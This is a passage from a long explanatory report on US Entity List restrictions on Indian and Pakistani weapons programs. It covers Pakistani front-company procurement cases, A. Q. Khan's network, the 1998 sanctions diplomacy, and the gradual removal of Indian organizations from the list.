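Pakistan had less industry than India, and its weapons laboratories depended more on equipment from abroad. The Entity List required American companies to get a license before selling these laboratories anything. Pakistani trading firms got around this by ordering in their own names or through foreign brokers, and the United States has kept adding such firms to the list. The list had 22 Pakistani organizations in October 2001. In November 2024 it had 162 entities in Pakistan, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Exports to Pakistan to Address Diversion Concerns* (2024). Many of the later names are suppliers. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the 2001 entries covered whole categories of plants.

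### How a listed laboratory buys

Suppose the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) wants an American pressure sensor. It gives the order to a private trading firm in Islamabad, which passes it to a broker in South Africa, Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates. The broker orders the sensor from the manufacturer, names a local hospital or factory as the user, and then ships the sensor on to Pakistan. The money takes the same route, so the American company deals only with the broker.

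If American officials discover the arrangement, they can add the trading firm to the list, but its owners can then register another company. This is much quicker than listing one, which requires evidence and the agreement of several agencies.

The Bureau of Export Administration evidently knew about this trade in 1998, when the Pakistani firms it listed included ANZ Importers and Exporters and Orient Importers and Exporters, both in Islamabad. The Indian companies on the list were mostly manufacturers, such as Bharat Electronics. A small importer can close its office and open another under a new name, but a manufacturer has factories, staff and American suppliers, so it cannot easily disappear and has good reason to want its name off the list.

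### Triggered spark gaps, 2003

Asher Karni, an Israeli living in Cape Town, owned an electronics business called Top-Cape Technology. Around August 2002, a Pakistani businessman named Humayun Khan asked him for certain Tektronix oscilloscopes useful for testing nuclear weapons and missiles. Khan owned Pakland PME, an Islamabad firm, and was the authorized distributor in Pakistan for Tektronix, an American company. He therefore knew these models needed a license, and he warned Karni not to reveal where they were going, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Pakistani Businessman Indicted for Trafficking in Nuclear Detonators and Testing Equipment* (2005).

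Karni bought one oscilloscope from a New York firm in March 2003 and two more in August, and sent all three to Pakistan. He and Khan were also trying to fill a $1.3 million order for another Pakistani customer. After Karni told the New York firm to keep quiet about the user, it balked at a second order, for 36 oscilloscopes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of oscilloscopes ... and proliferation risks*.

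In June 2003 Khan asked for triggered spark gaps, a type of high-speed electrical switch. Hospitals use them in lithotripters, machines that break up kidney stones. They can also set off a nuclear weapon, whose many detonators must fire almost simultaneously.

The manufacturer, PerkinElmer, was in Massachusetts, but Karni first asked its French sales representative, who told him to certify that the switches would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni declined to continue, but Khan persuaded him, and Karni found a broker in Secaucus, New Jersey, who ordered 200. The shipping papers described the switches as electrical equipment for a hospital in Soweto, according to the Observer Research Foundation (2004), an Indian research institute. One hospital would need far fewer than 200 for its kidney patients.

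In July an anonymous informant told American agents about the order. PerkinElmer agreed to disable the switches, and in October agents tracked the first 66 to Cape Town and then through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. On 11 December American agents searched the New Jersey broker's offices while South African police searched Karni's. Agents arrested Karni at Denver airport on 1 January 2004.

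Karni pleaded guilty to five felonies and helped the investigators. A judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison in August 2005, although the sentencing guidelines suggested 87 to 108 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005). A grand jury had indicted Khan that April, but he was apparently in Pakistan. An official at Pakistan's embassy said he knew of no American request to detain Khan, Dawn reported.

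The Entity List played little part in this case. Pakland was not on the list in 2001, but the goods needed a license for any buyer in Pakistan, which led Khan to look for a broker abroad. Listing Pakland would not have helped much, because Karni ordered through his own company. One order failed because the New York firm became suspicious, and a tip from an informant made the other worthless to the buyer.

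The Arms Control Association's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* cites a Reuters report from March 2005, after Karni's arrest, that Pakistan was still acquiring material and equipment abroad for its nuclear weapons program.

### The Business World network

The Entity List mattered more in a case that prosecutors made public in January 2020. They accused five men connected with Business World, a front company in Rawalpindi, of buying American goods for two listed organizations, the PAEC and the Advanced Engineering Research Organization (AERO). The bureau had listed AERO in 2014 for using front companies to supply Pakistan's cruise missile and drone programs. One of the men was in Pakistan, two were in Canada, one was in Hong Kong and one was in England.

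The indictment describes 38 exports from 29 American companies between September 2014 and October 2019, according to the US Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted for Operating an International Procurement Network*. Most of the companies made only one of these shipments, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern. Prosecutors did not accuse any of them of knowing about the scheme. The front companies posed as the buyers, the users and the source of the money, and the exporters unknowingly listed false recipients on their export papers.

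A company that checked every name against the Entity List could still have made these sales, because neither AERO nor the PAEC appeared in the paperwork. But because both were listed, any unlicensed shipment to them was illegal, and prosecutors could bring charges even over goods that most buyers in Pakistan could import freely.

The charges had little immediate effect on the five men, none of whom was in custody when prosecutors announced the case. The allegations had not gone to trial.

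Another network allegedly ran for even longer. *Pakistani Man Indicted for Smuggling* (Davenport, 2025) reports that American officials arrested Mohammad Jawaid Aziz, a Pakistani-Canadian, as he crossed from Canada into Washington state in March 2025. Prosecutors say his Canadian company exported millions of dollars' worth of American goods to Pakistan's listed nuclear, missile and drone programs between 2003 and 2019.

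### A. Q. Khan's exports

Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) was on the Entity List from June 1997. Over the next six years Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built KRL, went on selling its technology to other countries. (He and Humayun Khan are different people.) In the 1970s he had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and had taken designs for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. From the late 1980s he and his partners supplied designs, parts or complete centrifuges to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

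In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto. It was carrying centrifuge parts for Libya that a Malaysian factory had made for Khan's network. Libya renounced its weapons program that December and later handed over documents from the network, including a bomb design. Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

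The Entity List could not stop these sales because it restricted American goods going to KRL, while Khan was sending European designs and parts made in Asia to foreign buyers. Much of the trade went through Dubai and never needed an American license.

Khan's network used brokers, distant factories and false papers, much as Pakistan's importers did, but KRL's buyers did not learn to smuggle because of American restrictions. Khan had begun building the network in the 1970s, when he bought parts in Europe for Pakistan's first centrifuges, about twenty years before the 1997 listing. The State Department imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies connected with the network in January 2009, almost five years after Khan's confession.

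### Chinese reactors and missile technology

Pakistan could also buy some things openly from the Chinese government, which had already helped Pakistan with its bomb. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold KRL about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges, and American intelligence agencies concluded that China had also delivered M-11 short-range ballistic missiles.

China has since built six power reactors in Pakistan. The four at Chashma began operating between 2000 and 2017, and two larger ones near Karachi followed in 2021 and 2022. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it accepted a rule against selling reactors to countries that, like Pakistan, don't place all their nuclear facilities under international safeguards. China argued that an agreement made before it joined allowed the later reactors, but the United States disputed this. China also supplies the fuel, so Pakistan's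 nuclear power stations avoided a shortage like India's.

Chinese help with missiles continued. IndraStra Global's *US Imposes Sanctions on Pakistan’s Ballistic Missile Entities* (2024) identifies the vehicle that carries and launches Pakistan's longest-range missile as a Chinese design, the WS21200.

American export denials mattered much less for large equipment because China supplied what Pakistan could not build. The United States would not have sold Pakistan reactors or missiles even without the Entity List, so the list changed little for such equipment.

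But China evidently did not meet all of the Pakistani laboratories' needs for smaller items, or they would have had little reason to pay intermediaries for American goods through dozens of separate orders. Some American instruments may have been better than the Chinese ones, and the laboratories may have needed parts for American machines they already owned. The listings probably made these purchases slower and more expensive, though it is hard to say by how much.

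The United States has also acted against Pakistan's Chinese suppliers. In March 2025 it listed Zibo Topred, a trading company, for contributing to Pakistan's nuclear work. The listing restricts what American companies can sell to Zibo Topred, but does not prevent it from selling Chinese goods to Pakistan.

### What the programs achieved

Pakistan first tested the solid-fuel Shaheen-I missile in April 1999, five months after the new listings took effect. It tested the longer-range Shaheen-II in March 2004, its first cruise missile, the Babur, in August 2005, and the Shaheen-III in March 2015. Pakistan's government says the Shaheen-III has a range of 2,750 km, more than any other missile the country has tested, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). In January 2017 Pakistan tested the Ababeel, which it says can carry several warheads. The National Development Complex, which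 works on the Shaheen missiles, was on the Entity List throughout this period.

The PAEC also expanded its production of plutonium, which allows lighter warheads than enriched uranium does. It had one production reactor at Khushab in 1998 and four by about 2015. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Pakistan had about 170 nuclear warheads.

Pakistan made steady progress with missiles, but its space program fell far behind under the same American restrictions. Its space agency, SUPARCO, has not put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket, and China launched Pakistan's communications satellite PakSat-1R in 2011. India's space agency was flying its own rockets to orbit while its main centers were on the list. Money, experience and the government's priorities therefore seem to have mattered more than the listings.

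### New names, 2014 to 2026

The bureau added seven Pakistani organizations in December 2016, seven more in March 2018, and larger groups after that. The table lists the main additions since 2021.

| When | Pakistani names added | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 11 | Unsafeguarded nuclear activities and ballistic missiles |
| June 2022 | 3 | Risk of diversion to nuclear and missile uses |
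| March, June and September 2023 | 13 | Nuclear and missile work |
| October 2024 | 16 | Nine for acting as fronts or buying agents for AERO, seven for missile work |
| January 2025 | 1 | Missile work |
| March 2025 | 19 | 12 for unsafeguarded nuclear activities, seven for missile work |

The 2023 figures combine *Exports to 37 Entities Restricted*, *Exports to 43 Entities Restricted* and *Exports to 28 Entities Restricted*, three summaries by the American law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The firm's *Exports Restricted to 13 More Entities* covers the single addition in January 2025.

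The News' *US updates entry list, adding 26 entities including 9 from Pakistan* quotes the Commerce Department on nine fronts, added in October 2024, that bought goods for AERO. AERO itself had been on the list for ten years. The fronts had been obtaining American goods since 2010, according to Dawn. The bureau applied a presumption of denial to all 16 Pakistani additions.

The firms listed the following March had names such as Global Traders, Supply Source Co. and Resource Enterprises, and an American sales clerk would learn nothing about them from the names. The Federal Register's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) also explains that a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a firm by majority vote. Removing one requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a Pakistani firm on the list.

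The bureau named no more Pakistani firms in the rest of 2025. A rule in September corrected a typing error in one Pakistani entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In October, the bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added names in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Then the additions stopped for about a year. In June 2026 Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*, citing Reuters, reported that the administration was delaying new listings to avoid tension with China. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared the list to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles". The next additions came in November 2026 and named seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*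 (2026). Although the pause was about China, American exporters would not have found any new Pakistani front company on the list during that time either.

In September 2025 the bureau issued a broader rule that would automatically extend the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. It suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule might miss many of Pakistan's fronts, because it would cover a subsidiary of a listed organization but not a firm owned by a private trader who works for a laboratory on commission.

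### Six categories for the whole country

Unlisted Pakistani traders could import many useful American goods without a license, as long as they hid any weapons use. In November 2024 the bureau began requiring a license to send six categories of these goods to anyone in Pakistan, because listed organizations and their front companies had been seeking them.

Three of the categories cover specialized processing equipment. The others are corrosion-resistant pipes and valves, general-purpose electronic equipment, and magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. Together, the categories include particle accelerators, pumps, welders, oscilloscopes and spectrometers. The bureau controlled some of these items for nuclear reasons until 2016.

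Like the country-wide policy of 1998, the rule applies whatever name a buyer uses, but it is much milder. Officials review each application and refuse it if they find an unacceptable risk of diversion, instead of refusing as a matter of policy. The bureau expected only 55 more applications a year, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register, so the burden on ordinary trade was probably small.

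Foreign brokers remained a problem. The oscilloscopes and spark gaps in the Karni case already needed a license for every buyer in Pakistan, but Karni obtained them by having them sent to South Africa. The 2024 rule makes it harder for a new trading firm in Islamabad to order directly from an American company, but it does less to stop a broker in a third country who lies about where the goods will end up.

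The rule also affected nuclear inspections. The power reactors at Chashma and Karachi are under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, but they are still on the Entity List because the PAEC's entry covers all its reactors. Exporters cannot use the exemption that normally lets them send equipment for the agency's inspections without a license. The same problem affects a Pakistani defense laboratory that the international chemical weapons organization has approved for its own work.

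### Sanctions on the National Development Complex

On 18 December 2024 the State Department imposed separate sanctions on the National Development Complex and three Karachi companies that it said had supplied the complex. The complex had been trying to buy missile-testing equipment and special vehicle chassis for launching missiles, according to the department's *U.S. Sanctions on Four Entities Contributing to Pakistan's Ballistic Missile Program* (2024). The sanctions freeze any property the four have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them.

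American companies had needed a license to sell to the complex since 1997, and it is unlikely to have had much property in the United States, so the sanctions probably changed little in its direct dealings with Americans. They may matter more to foreign banks and suppliers that want to avoid trouble with the American government.

The announcement was also a political warning. The next day Jonathan Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said that Pakistan was developing long-range missiles and equipment for testing much larger rocket motors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's New Long-Range Missile Development* (2025). He said Pakistan could eventually be able to strike the United States. This was a new concern, since the 1998 measures were about an arms race in South Asia.

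### Pakistan's objections

Pakistan's foreign ministry called the December sanctions "unfortunate and biased" and said they would worsen the region's military imbalance. The ministry said in *Pakistan's reaction to the imposition of US sanctions on National Development Complex* that the country's strategic weapons exist to defend its sovereignty and keep the peace in South Asia. Pakistani officials have long described these weapons as a deterrent against India. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, who had run the military's nuclear planning, said the Shaheen-III needed its long range to reach Indian islands in the Bay of Bengal.

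In its *Statement by the Spokesperson regarding the US decision to impose sanctions*, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also complains that earlier listings rested on "mere suspicion" and involved goods that no international export control regime covers. Both points have some merit. The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a firm has been, or might become, involved in weapons work, and it publishes a sentence or two of explanation without the evidence. Many of the goods are ordinary, but ordinary goods can be useful in weapons work. The Business World indictment is also far more detailed than a mere suspicion would be, although no court had tested it when prosecutors announced the case.

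Pakistan's main grievance is unequal treatment. In the same statement, the ministry says some countries have waived licensing requirements on advanced military technology for "their favoured states". It does not name India, but the comparison is obvious, because the United States has taken almost all of India's organizations off the list while adding dozens from Pakistan. Pakistanis had an earlier example in the Karni case. Dawn's *US indicts Pakistani trader* (2005) pointed out that Karni had also admitted illegal exports to India, but that prosecutors had charged no Indian.

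American officials could reply that Pakistan's record is worse. A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to three countries, and India has no comparable case. Pakistani front companies have also kept deceiving American exporters, which is a good reason to list those particular firms.

Khan's exports explain the recent listings less well. The bureau said it added the firms in March 2025 because they had contributed to Pakistan's own missiles and unsafeguarded nuclear activities. India also keeps nuclear plants outside safeguards, and it has tested a missile with almost twice the range of the Shaheen-III.

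## Whether the listings changed Indian or Pakistani policy

A government may list a foreign laboratory to deny it equipment, to press the laboratory's government to change course, to punish that government, or to warn other countries against doing the same. Denial can work even if the targeted government never changes its mind, but pressure works only if that government does something it would not otherwise have done. Punishment works if it hurts the targeted government, and a warning may work in a country that is never listed.

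American officials had all four purposes in mind in 1998. The Commerce Department presented its controls as a way to hinder weapons work. The State Department said in an 18 June fact sheet on the sanctions as a whole, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that it wanted to influence India and Pakistan as much as possible and to send "a strong message to would-be nuclear testers". Officials rarely spoke of punishment in public, but Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott wrote privately that India must face "an ongoing price" for staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

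The listings did make some equipment harder to buy. It is much less clear that they changed either government's policy.

### What the United States asked for

The UN Security Council made the broadest demands in Resolution 1172, which it adopted unanimously on 6 June 1998 (United Nations, *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted*, 1998). The Council demanded an end to testing and called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons (UN Security Council, *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security*, 1998). It imposed no sanctions and only "encouraged" other states to prevent exports that could help the two weapons programs, so each supplier could decide what to sell.

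Talbott led the American negotiations. He met the Indian envoy, Jaswant Singh, 14 times in seven countries between June 1998 and September 2000, according to Brookings' page for Talbott's memoir, *Engaging India*. Singh became foreign minister in December 1998. Talbott held parallel talks with Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad. In November 1998 Talbott publicly named five steps he wanted both governments to take.

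| Subject | What the Security Council asked for | What Talbott asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | No more tests; join the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty without conditions | Sign and ratify the treaty | Neither country has announced a test since May 1998; neither has signed |
| Weapons material | Stop producing it | Stop producing it | Both agreed to negotiate a treaty on the subject, but production continued |
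| Missiles and deployment | Stop developing nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; do not deploy nuclear weapons | Limit missile development, flight tests and storage, and the basing of nuclear-capable aircraft | Both tested new missiles in April 1999 and many more later |
| Exports | Confirm policies against exporting weapons technology | Tighten export controls | India later agreed to stricter controls; A. Q. Khan sold Pakistani centrifuge technology until 2003 |
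| Relations between the two | Resume talks, including on Kashmir | Hold frequent, high-level talks | Talks resumed in October 1998; the two armies fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, in mid-1999 |

The United States reduced its demands during 1998. At first it also wanted international safeguards on all nuclear facilities in both countries, according to The Diplomat's *Behind the Scenes of US Nuclear Diplomacy With India* (2024). By December Talbott had cut about a dozen international demands to four, which he listed for Singh in *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh* (1998): the test-ban treaty, a halt in producing weapons material, restraint in missiles and deployment, and export controls. With definite progress on these, he wrote, the two countries could "get past sanctions".

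Talbott did not expect India to disarm. He told Singh the United States recognized that India would not soon join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or give up missile tests. He wanted India to limit the number of missile types it developed, preferably to the two land-based types already being developed, to forgo sea-launched missiles, and to store warheads apart from missiles and launchers.

### What the two governments did

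India and Pakistan have met only the demand to stop testing. India announced on 13 May 1998 that its test series was over. The Commerce Department published the names six months later, so the listings cannot have caused that decision. They might have helped sustain it, though there is little evidence either way.

The Congressional Research Service noted that many experts thought five tests were too few to perfect India's weapons. India therefore had a technical reason to test again, and the prospect of renewed sanctions may have helped deter it. But Prime Minister Atal Behari Vajpayee told parliament in August 1998 that India could keep its deterrent credible without more tests. If he believed that, India gave up little by observing its moratorium on testing.

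In September 1998 both prime ministers told the UN General Assembly that they were ready to move toward the test-ban treaty. Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif said he expected sanctions to end in return. These statements came before the listings, and neither government signed the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, which made it hard for American diplomats to press other countries to join. According to Washington Monthly, the vote undermined Clinton's leverage with India.

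Pakistan responded most clearly to financial pressure. In July 1998 it agreed to join negotiations on weapons material, reportedly because the United States had announced that it would not block International Monetary Fund lending. The next month Japan said it would support that lending in return for Pakistan's assurance that it would not transfer nuclear technology. Khan kept supplying foreign buyers despite this assurance, which Pakistan gave under severe financial pressure.

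Both arsenals have grown since 1998. India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. India's total rose slightly in 2025, while Pakistan's stayed about the same. In 1998 Pakistan was thought to have only about an eighth as much weapons material as India, so it has apparently narrowed the gap a great deal.

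India has also done much of what Talbott hoped to prevent. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India may have begun to carry a few warheads on a submarine that makes occasional patrols. If so, it has a sea-based force and keeps some warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. In March 2024, India tested a multiple-warhead version of its Agni-V missile.

None of the American demands had been met by the end of the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's review of Talbott's memoir. *Washington Monthly* credits Talbott with one success, India's agreement to stricter export controls in return for cooperation in space and other high technology, but considers this the demand that mattered least to India's nuclear program. Talbott himself conceded that his Indian counterpart, Jaswant Singh, had achieved more of his objectives (Rediff, *'Jaswant achieved more of his objectives than I'*, 2004).

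### The list in the Rome talks

The best evidence of how the Indian government reacted to the list comes from Talbott's seventh round of talks with Singh, held in Rome the week after Commerce published the names. Talbott described the talks in a secret memo, since declassified, *Memorandum to General Ralston, VCJCS, from Strobe Talbott* (1998).

Singh's team complained about the publication of the list and about delayed World Bank loans, and barely acknowledged that Clinton had just eased the financial sanctions. They were "not prepared to move at all" on the American demands.

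One meeting a week later is limited evidence of whether the listings changed policy. Talbott gave other reasons for the deadlock, none involving trade. Vajpayee led a weak coalition that expected to lose several state elections, and the opposition Congress Party was attacking him for being soft on the test-ban treaty. Nationalists in his own party wanted to bring Singh down.

The list may even have made Singh's position harder. In his December letter, Talbott summarized India's first principle as refusing to take orders or submit to pressure, and he promised to avoid giving the impression that the United States was issuing instructions. Publishing more than 200 Indian names just before a meeting probably did not help him keep that promise. Still, Singh told Talbott privately that he hoped to persuade his government to adopt some limits on its forces, and the two agreed to continue the talks.

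### How the United States lost leverage

Congress began to relax the sanctions within two months of India's first test. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat, and it planned wheat auctions for mid-July. American farmers could not compete without government export credit, which the Glenn Amendment had cut off. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credit for a year, and the House quickly agreed. American farmers won the contract, according to the Arms Control Association.

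Senator John Glenn, who had written the sanctions law, threatened to block a broader waiver in that bill. The Senate adopted one a few days later, while he was away training for a space flight. Clinton used it in November to restore government trade finance and lift the restrictions on bank lending. The waiver did not cover arms or dual-use exports, so the Entity List made up a larger share of the remaining pressure once most of the financial pressure ended.

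Talbott warned Singh in December that this waiver authority would lapse if India made no substantial progress. India met none of the four demands over the next year, but Congress made the authority permanent and the Commerce Department began removing Indian entries from the Entity List. India's government could reasonably conclude that it would get relief by waiting.

The financial penalties for India were small from the start. It lost about $12 million in direct aid and $9 million in housing loan guarantees from its 1998 package, while about $92 million a year in food aid could continue.

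Other countries' support was also uneven. Japan suspended nearly $1 billion in aid loans to India, and Germany, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark imposed lesser penalties. But Talbott complained that India was working around the United States through Russia and France. He said he knew the French were offering India political and commercial ties that would fill the gap left by American sanctions, though French officials denied it when he visited Paris.

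The United States waived the last Glenn sanctions in September 2001 because it wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism. Wagner reported that India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, welcomed the waiver but said the sanctions had meant nothing for the economy "except for certain defense supplies". The economic data broadly support him, though as finance minister he had reason to play down the damage.

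### The case against automatic sanctions

Critics argued early on that the Glenn Amendment was badly designed. In *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy* (Brookings, 1998), Richard Haass and Morton Halperin, two former White House officials, compared its automatic penalties to a light switch. They wanted the president to be able to offer or withhold relief depending on how the two countries behaved.

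Haass and Halperin thought it unrealistic to expect India or Pakistan to give up weapons they had learned to build. They also thought sanctions could do harm, especially in Pakistan, where economic collapse might leave an unstable state with nuclear weapons. Supporters of sanctions replied that other countries would follow if India and Pakistan seemed to go unpunished. Haass and Halperin answered that both countries would suffer anyway, from the cost of their arsenals, lost foreign investment and a greater danger of catastrophic war.

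Even these critics, who objected to restricting trade and aid as punishment, would have kept controls to deny India and Pakistan technology that could help their nuclear and missile programs. A short Entity List limited to weapons laboratories would have fit their proposal.

*Feasible deals with India and Pakistan after the nuclear tests*, a 1998 article in *Asian Survey*, described three ways the dispute might end. The United States might lift sanctions in return for signatures on the test-ban treaty, or accept less, such as more openness about export controls. Or American business might get the sanctions removed without any substantial agreement. The outcome was closest to the third, although the final step in removing the sanctions came because of the war on terrorism rather than pressure from business.

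India's leaders tested even though they knew that the law made sanctions almost certain, which supports the critics on this point. Vajpayee's party had long favored testing, and its coalition's program of April 1998 promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Sanctions imposed afterward could not undo the tests, and the president had nothing to offer under the law in exchange for restraint until Congress changed it.

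### Countries that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this way of judging sanctions misses most of their successes. He finds that since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programs already under way, but the threat of sanctions has deterred other countries from starting them.

Counting only the sanctions that were imposed understates how well the threat of sanctions works, because the countries that end up under sanctions are the ones that care least about them. Political scientists call this a selection effect. Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on American trade or military protection and drop the idea for fear of losing it. The other two go ahead, the United States sanctions both, and neither stops. A count of imposed sanctions would show two failures and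 no successes, even though the threat worked in eight of the ten cases.

Nicholas Miller tested the argument with global data from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile of him. Julia MacDonald, one of the scholars who reviewed his later book for the international security forum ISSF, found his account of the role of sanctions convincing.

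American protection could also explain the statistics. A protected country has less need for a bomb, so it might never start a program even without a threat of sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan are stronger evidence for Miller because both faced serious enemies and had begun weapons work before they gave it up. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he argues that a threat can stop a program in progress if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

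India's case cannot settle this dispute, because Miller and the critics would both expect sanctions to fail against a long-established program, especially in a country that depended little on the United States. India had already exploded a device when Congress passed the Glenn Amendment, so the law came too late to deter it from starting.

There is some evidence that American pressure delayed further Indian tests. India called off a test in late 1995 after American diplomats intervened, and *Washington Monthly*, drawing on Talbott's memoir, reports that Clinton dissuaded Prime Minister Narasimha Rao from testing in 1996. These may be two accounts of the same episode. Rao's restraint did not bind the government that took office in 1998.

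Pakistan is harder to reconcile with Miller's argument because it depended heavily on foreign lenders and still built and tested a bomb. But it had begun its weapons program in the 1970s, and American presidents waived the penalties for most of the 1980s, so its leaders had reason to doubt that the penalties would be enforced. They may also have held back from testing before India did. Sharif said Pakistan could have tested years earlier, and the Congressional Research Service judged that Pakistan's leaders knew they had the most to lose internationally by testing first.

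After India's tests, Pakistani leaders faced intense pressure at home to respond. Talbott warned Pakistan's foreign minister that a test would make the country the net loser in its rivalry with India. The threat of sanctions may have helped keep Pakistan from testing first, but it did not stop Pakistan from testing after India did.

The sanctions' value as a warning to other countries depended partly on how the United States treated India and Pakistan. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by CNAS, a Washington research institute, Miller explains that a government must believe both that it will face sanctions if it seeks a bomb and that it can avoid them if it does not. He worries that the United States has punished countries such as Libya and Iran even after they accepted limits. India and Pakistan, by contrast, received relief without accepting the limits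 Talbott had asked for. Another government might conclude that sanctions are brief, although it could not count on the United States needing its help as it needed Pakistan's in 2001.

Since 1998, only North Korea has joined the countries that have tested nuclear weapons. It had little trade with the United States to lose, so it fits Miller's description of countries that sanctions do not deter. The restraint of most other countries is consistent with his argument, but it is not evidence that the Entity List deterred them. No law tied a listing to a nuclear test, and a government deciding whether to start a weapons program would worry far more about losing American loans, trade and military protection than about its laboratories needing a license to buy an oscilloscope.

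## How India's organizations were taken off the list, 2004 to 2025

The shortened list of October 2001 named 16 Indian organizations. The United States removed one of them in 2004, three in 2005, nine in 2011 and the last three in 2025. The last three included BARC, India's main nuclear weapons laboratory. The only part of the 1998 listings still in force for India is an entry covering certain types of nuclear plant.

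In return, India tightened controls on its exports and opened its civilian reactors to international inspection. It ended no weapons program, and it continued to make plutonium, develop longer-range missiles and add warheads while its organizations came off the list.

### The sequence of exchanges

The table includes two steps, in 2008 and 2018, that removed no names but made it easier for India to buy foreign technology.

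| Date | Removed from the list | What India gave | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2004 | ISRO headquarters | Assurances about how it would buy and use American goods | Seven ISRO units, four DRDO laboratories, Bharat Dynamics and the atomic energy bodies |
| August 2005 | Reactors 1 and 2 at Tarapur, Rajasthan and Kudankulam; three ISRO units | A new export-control law; safeguards at the three sites, which it had already accepted | Four ISRO units, the DRDO laboratories, Bharat Dynamics, BARC, IGCAR, Indian Rare Earths and unsafeguarded plants |
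| September 2008: suppliers' waiver | None | Separation of civilian from military reactors, wider safeguards, a continued halt to testing | Everything still on the list |
| January 2011 | The last four ISRO units, four DRDO laboratories, Bharat Dynamics | A commitment to follow the rules of four export-control groups | The atomic energy bodies; any item meant for nuclear weapons or their missiles |
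| August 2018: easier licensing | None | Membership of three of the four groups | The atomic energy bodies |
| January 2025 | BARC, IGCAR, Indian Rare Earths | No new limit on weapons | Unsafeguarded reactors; reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water plants |

Four presidents, two from each party, each took at least one of these steps.

### The Next Steps partnership, 2004 and 2005

President Bush and Prime Minister Vajpayee committed their countries to a strategic partnership in November 2001, less than two months after Bush waived the last Glenn sanctions. In January 2004 they announced the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a series of reciprocal measures on civilian space, nuclear safety, missile defense and high-technology trade.

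The Bureau of Industry and Security's *India* (2004) made the first changes to the Entity List under this program on 22 September. It removed ISRO's headquarters in Bangalore, so equipment for an unlisted institute no longer needed a license just because it passed through the headquarters' stores. Exporters also no longer needed a license to send EAR99 goods to the seven ISRO units still on the list. The rule eased the terms for supplying four safeguarded reactors with "balance of plant" equipment, the turbines and other machinery that turn a reactor's heat into electricity.

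A misprint made the terms for this power-station equipment look stricter than officials intended. A week later the bureau reissued the entries in a corrected *India* (2004) and extended the presumption of approval to items that only the United States controlled for nuclear reasons.

India made its larger contribution in June 2005, when it enacted the Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems Act. The law prohibits unlicensed exports that could help another country or a terrorist group build such weapons, and it covers brokers and goods in transit. It also contains a catch-all control much like the American one. The law met Talbott's 1998 request for stricter export controls but did not limit India's own arsenal.

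Bush and the new prime minister, Manmohan Singh, declared the Next Steps program complete on 18 July 2005. On 30 August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Removal of License Requirements for Exports and Reexports to India* (2005) ended license requirements for most Indian buyers of items that the United States controlled for nuclear reasons but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not. The bureau expected the change to save companies 150 to 200 applications a year.

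The same rule removed three ISRO units and three pairs of reactors from the list. International inspectors already monitored the reactors at Tarapur and Rajasthan, and India had agreed to safeguards at Kudankulam when it bought that plant from Russia, so India made no new concessions at these sites. The United States had stopped treating inspected power stations like weapons plants, a change it could have made in 1998.

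### Dividing the reactors

In July 2005, Bush and Singh announced a plan to resume civilian nuclear trade. India would divide its nuclear plants into civilian and military groups and put the civilian ones under safeguards.

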